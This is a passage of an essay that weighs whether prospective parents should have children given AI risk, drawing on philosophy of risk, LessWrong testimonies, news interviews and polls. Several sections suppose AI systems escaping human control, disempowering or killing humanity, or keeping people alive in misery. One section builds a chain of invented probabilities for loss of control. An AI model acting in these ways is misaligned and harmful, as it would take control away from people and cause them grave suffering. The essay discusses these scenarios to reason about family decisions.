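His argument also raises the question of whose caution should count. Pettigrew imagines a climber roped to seven others who has to choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. Five of the group would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should descend, because cautious people who might be seriously harmed deserve extra consideration. Buchak goes further and holds that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew thinks this is too strong, because it would forbid taking a risk for someone if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it.

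Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should guide the decision. They suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent would more naturally explain why many people think the leader should descend, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. They add that deferring to other people's attitudes becomes unworkable when those people don't yet exist. They imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of the child being very happy or very unhappy. Growing up in that turmoil would make the child cautious. If she waited until her thirties, she would have a different child, who would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If she defers to the attitude of whichever child she has, she should always have made the other choice,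 because the first child's caution favors waiting and the second child's love of risk favors the earlier gamble.

She might avoid this by judging each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce, but that can favor an option that is worse in every outcome. In another case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a child faces the same gamble in a city or a suburb. Every possible life is slightly better in the suburb, but a city child would grow up to mind risk less. Judging each option by its own child's attitude would therefore favor the city. It seems better for parents to ask how much caution is reasonable when they decide for someone else than to guess at the temperament of a child they may never have.

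Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that trying to hasten extinction would probably make a long, miserable future more likely. Racing toward advanced AI, for example, might leave humanity disempowered but alive. This is a serious objection to Pettigrew's conclusion, but it doesn't apply to a couple deciding whether to have a child. Not having a child rules out that child's misery and puts nobody else in danger.

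### If every birth carries a risk

Parents have always known that a child might suffer terribly from illness, cruelty, war or despair. If a small chance of this made it wrong to have a child, nobody should ever have had one. Häyry's original argument and the strict asymmetry both imply this conclusion. Vance accepts it for the world as it is, although he thinks having children could become permissible if people made life safe enough.

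Most people will conclude from this that the arguments prove too much. *Against Anti-natalism* describes a playground where a child scrapes her knee, cries and is soon smiling again, and asks why anyone would prefer the playground empty. The example is a good reply to the view that any harm makes a life wrong to create. It doesn't answer someone worried about the rare child whose life contains little except suffering, because the other children's happiness is no comfort to that child.

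A defender of ordinary births might say that parents do nothing wrong by exposing a child to risks everyone faces, just as they do nothing wrong by having a child without wings. Vance answers that lacking wings doesn't hurt, whereas severe pain would be bad for people even if everyone had it. He is right that a harm isn't acceptable just because it is common. But people who have considered the ordinary risks and decided that life is worth them have already accepted some chance of a terrible life. They can't consistently decide against having a child merely because AI also poses some chance of one.

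### Tiny chances of enormous harms

Another weakness of the calculation is that anyone can make its result negative by imagining a bad enough life. A one-in-a-million chance of a life at −100 million lowers the expected value by 100, more than the 69.4 from the better outcomes. The person imagining this life doesn't have to show that it is likely, because they can offset any smaller probability by making the life worse.

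Many people conclude that they should ignore chances below some threshold. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, which is about choosing between charities, notes that people's considered judgments may depart from expected value when they aren't sure of the probabilities. Parents also seem to ignore tiny chances when they take children on car journeys or let them swim. But any exact threshold is arbitrary. A thousand separate dangers could also each fall below one in 100,000 and together add up to a chance of almost 1 percent.

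A 1 percent chance is not tiny in this sense. Vance puts an American's chance of dying in a traffic collision at 1.3 percent, and people install airbags and set speed limits because of that risk. If a couple believe that the chance of a terrible life is around 1 percent, they have no good reason to ignore it, but if they can say only that such a life is possible, they have much less reason to base their decision on it.

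### A chain of conditions

In reply to a despairing post about having children, one LessWrong member listed what would have to be true for AI to create a duty not to have them. Powerful AI would have to arrive during the child's life, be neither safe nor friendly, and make the world substantially worse for people. The member also listed AI killing everyone, doing so violently, and doing so with deliberate cruelty. The member saw no reason why an AI would bother with violence or cruelty, and thought a quick death would be no worse than a fatal accident.

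The list passes quickly over the outcome that matters most here. A world that is substantially worse for people who remain alive needs neither extinction nor deliberate cruelty. The chain of conditions for survival in terrible conditions is different, and invented numbers show how it might work:

- Powerful AI arrives while the child is alive: 80 percent.
- People lose control of it, or a few people use it to take control of everyone else: 30 percent.
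- Whoever or whatever is in charge leaves people alive: 50 percent.
- Conditions are bad enough to bring many lives below the zero level: 10 percent.
- This child is among those affected, and for long enough: 80 percent.

Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or just under 1 percent. The combination is improbable even though no single condition seems outlandish. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a future must be likely because we can imagine it vividly.

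The product is only as reliable as its most doubtful number. If the chance of such bad conditions were 1 percent instead of 10, the result would be about 0.1 percent, and at 50 percent it would be nearly 5 percent. Splitting an event into more steps can also make it look unlikely, since five steps at 50 percent each give about 3 percent and ten give about 0.1 percent. There may also be several separate routes to terrible conditions, and their chances add up. For example, a child could end up in such conditions through a war between states racing to build AI, even if nobody loses control of an AI system.

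The same LessWrong member urged worried readers to allow for the chance that their whole assessment was wrong, as followers of Harold Camping should have done. Camping was an American radio preacher who predicted that the world would end in 2011.

### What AI would have to add

For someone who would have had a child in a world without AI, the relevant figure is how much AI changes the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this person puts the ordinary chance of a life below the zero level at 2 percent and would accept up to 4 percent. If AI adds half a percentage point, the total is 2.5 percent and the decision should not change, but if it adds three points, the total is 5 percent and the decision should change. AI may also reduce ordinary risks by curing diseases or relieving pain. If it adds one point of risk and removes one of equal severity, the child's overall risk stays the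 same.

The same point applies to Vance's much larger estimate of 25 percent, which an additional, independent 1 percent risk raises to 25.75 percent. A reader who accepts 25 percent will hardly object to another three quarters of a point unless the new harm is far worse than the old ones. It could be, since ordinary misfortunes usually leave a person with some good years, and most end within a normal lifespan. The case for treating AI differently is strongest if it could cause suffering that is much more severe, lasts far longer or leaves no hope of relief.

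Weinberg suggested another difference in a Quartz essay about climate change. Parents can reduce many of the risks they impose by choosing a reliable partner, testing for genetic diseases, saving money or moving to a better school district. These steps would not help in a catastrophe that affected everyone. She concluded that if the most extreme climate forecasts were right, people should not have children who would suffer the consequences. A global AI-backed regime would pose a similar problem, since parents could not move their child out of its reach, and the relatives and doctors who might otherwise help would live under it too.

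But Weinberg made her conclusion conditional on the forecasts being right, and she cited earlier predictions that were wrong. In 1798 Thomas Malthus expected the population to outgrow its food supply, not foreseeing the technology that would prevent it. In the 1890s people feared that horse manure would bury their cities, shortly before cars replaced the horses. Such examples are a reason for humility, but they don't show that frightening forecasts are usually false, and people who feared a great European war in 1913 were right.

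## What prospective parents have decided and why

People who worry about AI have had to decide whether to have children without settling any of these arguments. Some have explained their choices publicly, mostly on LessWrong, a forum where people who expect AI to be dangerous gather. Their accounts show which reasons people give but not how common each reason is, because people who found the decision easy, or too painful to discuss, probably never wrote about it.

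*Should you have children?*, an essay that draws on a survey of the forum's posts about family planning, notes that the posts often concern the parents' own productivity, money and happiness. Its writer is surprised that the child gets so little attention, even from people who think a global catastrophe is fairly likely. Elsewhere, having children gets little discussion. When Shapira interviewed the two former Hollywood producers in December 2026, he complained that no one seems to ask the obvious personal questions that AI raises, such as whether to marry, have children or save for retirement. The episode runs nearly two hours and spends less than three minutes on having children.

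### Fear that the child will die young

One reader of Mowshowitz's advice for worried people commented that they would love to have children but were not going to, because they didn't want the children to die early. Few people give the child's death so plainly as their deciding reason. More often, they combine it with something they themselves would lose as parents.

Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), had hoped to raise a family and now expects that he won't. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. A reader told him he should say that he doesn't *want* a family, since he had a better than 90 percent chance of raising one if he tried. Jurkovic replied that raising a family means bringing up children from birth to 18, so AI will have stopped him if it kills everyone before then. The reader put the chance of his family dying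 within 20 years at far below 1 percent. They disagreed mostly about the forecast, and much less about what someone who believed it should do.

Another reader defended Jurkovic by comparing him to a couple whose genes mean that any child they had would probably die at three. Such a couple can reasonably say that they "can't" have biological children, although nothing physically prevents them. Jurkovic mourns a loss of his own, the experience of watching his children discover the world and helping them become good people. He doesn't argue that a short life would be bad for the child.

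David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told CNN for the September 2026 story by Shammas that he has no children, partly because of what might happen if people lose control of AI. He seems to be thinking mainly of death, though losing control could also mean misery or comfortable disempowerment. He thinks extinction would probably follow a loss of control, and in 2023 he initiated a public statement about that risk. According to Vesti.bg, he also said that if he were a parent, he would be outraged at the people gambling with his child's life.

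Some of the parents in the same story had their children before they were thinking about this danger. Molly Kinder, a mother of three who studies what AI does to jobs, read the warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school. She reacted as someone whose first task is to keep her children alive. A therapist from North Carolina carried a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter to meetings with congressional staff in Washington, and every meeting ended in tears. She believes that nothing she wanted for her daughter will happen. On the deprivation account, these mothers fear a very large loss, but we can't infer from their fear whether they would have decided against having children if they had known of the danger.

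### Fear that the child will suffer

Fear of suffering appears less often than fear of early death as the reason for a decision. The clearest case is a 2023 comment about a child who might suffer unimaginably. In a December 2022 LessWrong thread, a prospective parent asked whether their children would suffer if AI killed everyone. One person answered that in most such futures AI would kill quickly. Most of the other replies were about whether a short life is worth having.

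One person in that thread did advise against having children because of the conditions the children would live in. AI was only one of many horrible things this person expected in the coming decades, and they also listed much that is already wrong. They thought the children of rich parents would probably escape the worst. Money wouldn't protect anyone from extinction, so they must have been thinking of hardship that some people would survive.

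Oliver (2026), in *Maybe Baby*, describes a couple about his age who would be happy never to have grandchildren. They would understand if their children thought it wrong, even cruel, to have children. Their reasons included war, pandemics, climate change, AI and unaffordable housing. The word "cruel" suggests they were imagining how the grandchildren would live, but it isn't clear how much of their pessimism was due to AI.

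Oliver asked the couple whether they really expected something worse than the Black Death or the Second World War, and apparently they did. His question implies that if people were right to have children then, people are right to have them now. *Should you have children?* rejects this kind of reasoning, because people in terrible times may have had children only because everyone did or because they believed God commanded it.

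A reader of Jurkovic's essay objected that he had considered utopia and extinction but not a dystopia that lasted as long as the utopia. The reader imagined an AI that gave too much weight to keeping living people engaged with it. They also thought that being kept alive and drugged into happiness might be worse than death, which a strict hedonist would deny. The reader was criticizing Jurkovic's forecast and did not explain anyone's choice about children.

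We can't conclude from so few examples that the fear of suffering rarely affects people's decisions. This fear is distressing to write about, and someone who feels it may say only that the future looks bleak.

### The parents' own distress

The person who started the 2022 thread had wanted children throughout their adult life. For some years they planned to have them in case the predictions about AI were wrong, since their plans would matter most in the futures where humanity survived. As they neared the age for starting a family, and powerful AI seemed to be getting closer, they found it painful even to think about having children. They wondered whether it would be their fault if the children suffered.

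The parent of a toddler replied that this looked like the reaction many people have to climate change. They thought people in online communities pick up one another's alarm, and that the poster should step back if they noticed emotion driving the decision. A more sympathetic reader thought that despair comes with belonging to a community where some very vocal people expect AI soon, and that an ethical and intelligent person who felt it would ask these questions. Both could be right, since a fear picked up from other people can still be well founded.

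Someone else asked how the poster would feel if they gave up having children and no catastrophe came. A person who badly wants a family may find that harder to live with than years of worrying about a child. So distress doesn't always count against having children, and whether it does depends more on the person than on the forecast.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by waiting. The reader of Jurkovic's essay who dreaded being helpless to protect a baby looks forward to becoming a parent after superintelligence arrives, when they can give a child a safe home. In the discussion about having a baby in 2024, someone suggested that such an AI would probably find ways to extend fertility. Waiting lets a couple see how things turn out before they have a child. The plan fails if superintelligence takes decades to arrive, or if they are already too old to have children when it arrives and it does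 nothing to help them.

### Time taken from work on AI risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, explained in the 2022 thread why he didn't have a second child. He had once thought there was a 30 percent chance of powerful AI by 2040. He later raised that estimate above 70 percent, and by the time he wrote, he expected powerful AI even sooner, which he followed with a crying emoticon. He saw no clear answer for people in general, but he thought much depended on whether a person was working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would get in the way of that work. He thought it would in his own case.

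Kokotajlo's reason is what he could do for other people with the time a second child would take, not the child's own welfare. He could believe that ten happy years would be well worth having and still decide that he should spend the time trying to prevent the catastrophe. His reason therefore applies only to the small number of people whose work might make a difference.

At an event in 2021, LessWrong members debated whether to have children. Some argued that wanting a good world for their children makes people work harder on preventing disaster, and that raising a child is less "fake" than much of what they do. Others replied that children take time and attention from any major project and make it harder to give up an income or move to another country. They added that parenthood can commit people to believing that the world will change slowly.

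In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Wise thinks it is acceptable for people to make major personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers somewhat, and also to care more about the work than about a fulfilling personal life. She doubts that having children makes people, especially mothers, more productive. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field came to treat giving up children as a sign of dedication.

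The timing of parenthood's burdens and rewards also matters, because babies exhaust their parents and much of the satisfaction comes later. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote in the 2022 thread that this gives people who think disaster may be two years away a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant. That reason no longer applies if the parents expect to have ten or fifteen years.

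### Parents who went ahead

The same employee was having a child that year. They had worked at the institute for about four years, placed themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters, and offered their decision as evidence that they meant what they said. They were reacting to the suggestion that a child's joy depends on hope for the future. They thought it belittled children's everyday experience by treating it as less important than an adult's.

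Another member, active in the community since 2011, also expected powerful AI fairly soon. This person had two young children, didn't regret having them and thought a third was likely.

In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a woman expecting her second child says that before having her first, she assumed a baby would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years, because she would be less happy and the child would get little out of life until later. A month after that child was born, she suddenly and deeply felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Her experience is evidence that the rewards for a parent can come sooner than the institute's employee suggested, but it is weaker evidence about the rewards for the baby, who had lived for only a month.

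The Astral Codex Ten blogger had twins despite similar worries. His post *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* presents the end of the world as one of several worries he had while he and his wife were trying to conceive. He wondered whether one of them was infertile, whether they had eaten too many microplastics, and whether they would have an amazing child only for the world to end in 2027.

A writer who lives outside Philadelphia had hesitated to have a child because of climate change. According to Vesti.bg, a sentence her mother had written when making the same choice, that life is worth repeating, helped her decide. She found the sentence after her mother died and had it tattooed on her arm. Her son is now three and a half, and she has a constant, low-level worry about AI. She says she has to believe that her family has a future.

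Wise wrote about AI after she had children, so her essay defends a decision she had already made. When she asked her older children about it, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. It's unusual to hear from the people whose lives are in question, and they agree with their mother, but a child would find it hard to give her mother any other answer. Wise also says that her children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they lived through, and that they worry more about pandas losing their habitat than about AI. The question was about humans not lasting, so their answer covers dying early but not whether they would be glad to have been born into decades of misery.

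Wise mentions a couple who asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child despite the danger of nuclear war. The priest said yes, and their child became Wise's friend. A reader objected that this proves little, because if priests had told couples to wait, there might have been a baby boom in the 1990s, and those children would now be equally glad of the advice.

Wise also quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people "doing sensible and human things" such as bathing the children and chatting over a pint. The reader who questioned the priest story suspected that many survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and their children, would call that passage oversimplified or wrong. Lewis was writing about how to live until the bomb falls, but the survivors also had to live afterward. Wise says she hasn't thought through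 that possibility.

Her expectations have affected how she raises her children more than whether she is glad to have them. They still go to school, partly because, judging from the pandemic, she thinks they would be no happier at home. But she now takes them traveling more often during term and tries to live as though life might be short.

### What the polls ask about AI

Surveys reach people who don't write on forums, but their questions have been more about whether AI threatens humanity than about whether it affects plans for children. Vesti.bg reports that 64 percent of Americans think AI is somewhat or very likely to become powerful enough to pose a serious threat to humanity's survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned about a potential threat of this kind. Neither figure measures how many of those people have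 changed their minds about having a child.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the poll also found that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That worry isn't necessarily a fear of surviving in terrible conditions, because people can use AI for scams as well as tyranny, and of the two only tyranny is likely to make a whole life bad.

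### Climate change as a comparison

Researchers know more about how climate change affects decisions to have children than about how AI does. The essay *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant* collects several surveys and blames falling birth rates on climate change, nuclear war and capitalism.

| Survey | People asked | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet Planetary Health*, 2024 | 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 | 52% were hesitant to have children because of climate change |
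| YouGov for the Woodland Trust, 2023 | People in Britain aged 16 to 24 | Nearly one in four had decided to have fewer children than they would like because of the climate, or would consider it |
| Same survey | People in Britain aged 25 to 49 | 30% gave that answer |
| Data for Progress, 2024 | US voters under 45 | Half agreed that climate change will affect their decision |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | 770 US adults under 50 who were unlikely to have children | 57% simply didn't want them, and 38% were concerned about the state of the world apart from the environment |

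The essay calls low birth rates a rational response to a dangerous world, but its own figures support this only in part. Pew found that 47 percent of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have children, up from 37 percent in 2018. The most common reason had nothing to do with danger. If 38 percent of this group are worried about the state of the world, they make up about 18 percent of all childless adults under 50 (0.47 × 0.38). That is still many people, but their worries could be about anything from war to politics.

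The 52 percent figure is the easiest to misread because respondents could be hesitant and still fully intend to have children. Many were also years away from deciding, since American women have their first child at about 27 on average.

In "Eco-reproductive concerns in the age of climate change" (2020), Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 who were already taking climate change into account in their decisions about children. Of these, 59.8 percent were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child, and 96.5 percent were very or extremely concerned about the welfare of the children they had, expected or might have. Of the 400 who answered a question about what future they imagined, about 92 percent described a bad one.

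Everyone in the study was already worried, so these percentages don't measure how common such worries are among Americans. They do show that people with these worries are more troubled by what their child will suffer than by the child's carbon footprint. Worries about AI have no close equivalent to the footprint, because having a baby doesn't make dangerous AI more likely. The nearest is Kokotajlo's concern about the work a parent would leave undone.

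The question about welfare didn't separate an early death from a life of suffering, but hardly anyone expects climate change to kill everyone in a week. People who fear it for their children's sake are mostly imagining heat, scarcity and conflict that the children would live through. Their concern is therefore better evidence of how people respond to the prospect of surviving in terrible conditions than to the prospect of quick extinction. It suggests that the prospect of a hard life matters a great deal to some would-be parents, but not that they expect such a life to be worse than never being born.

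People may go on to do something different again. In the 1950s, American schools drilled children to shelter under their desks from nuclear bombs, yet the birth rate rose to more than three and a half children per woman. Couples then had less reliable contraception and were under more pressure to have families, so their behavior is a poor guide to what people who fear AI will do, but it does show that a baby boom can happen when fear of catastrophe is widespread. The LessWrong member who advised against having children had watched dozens of these discussions and thought they all ended with people doing what they wanted and finding reasons for it afterward.
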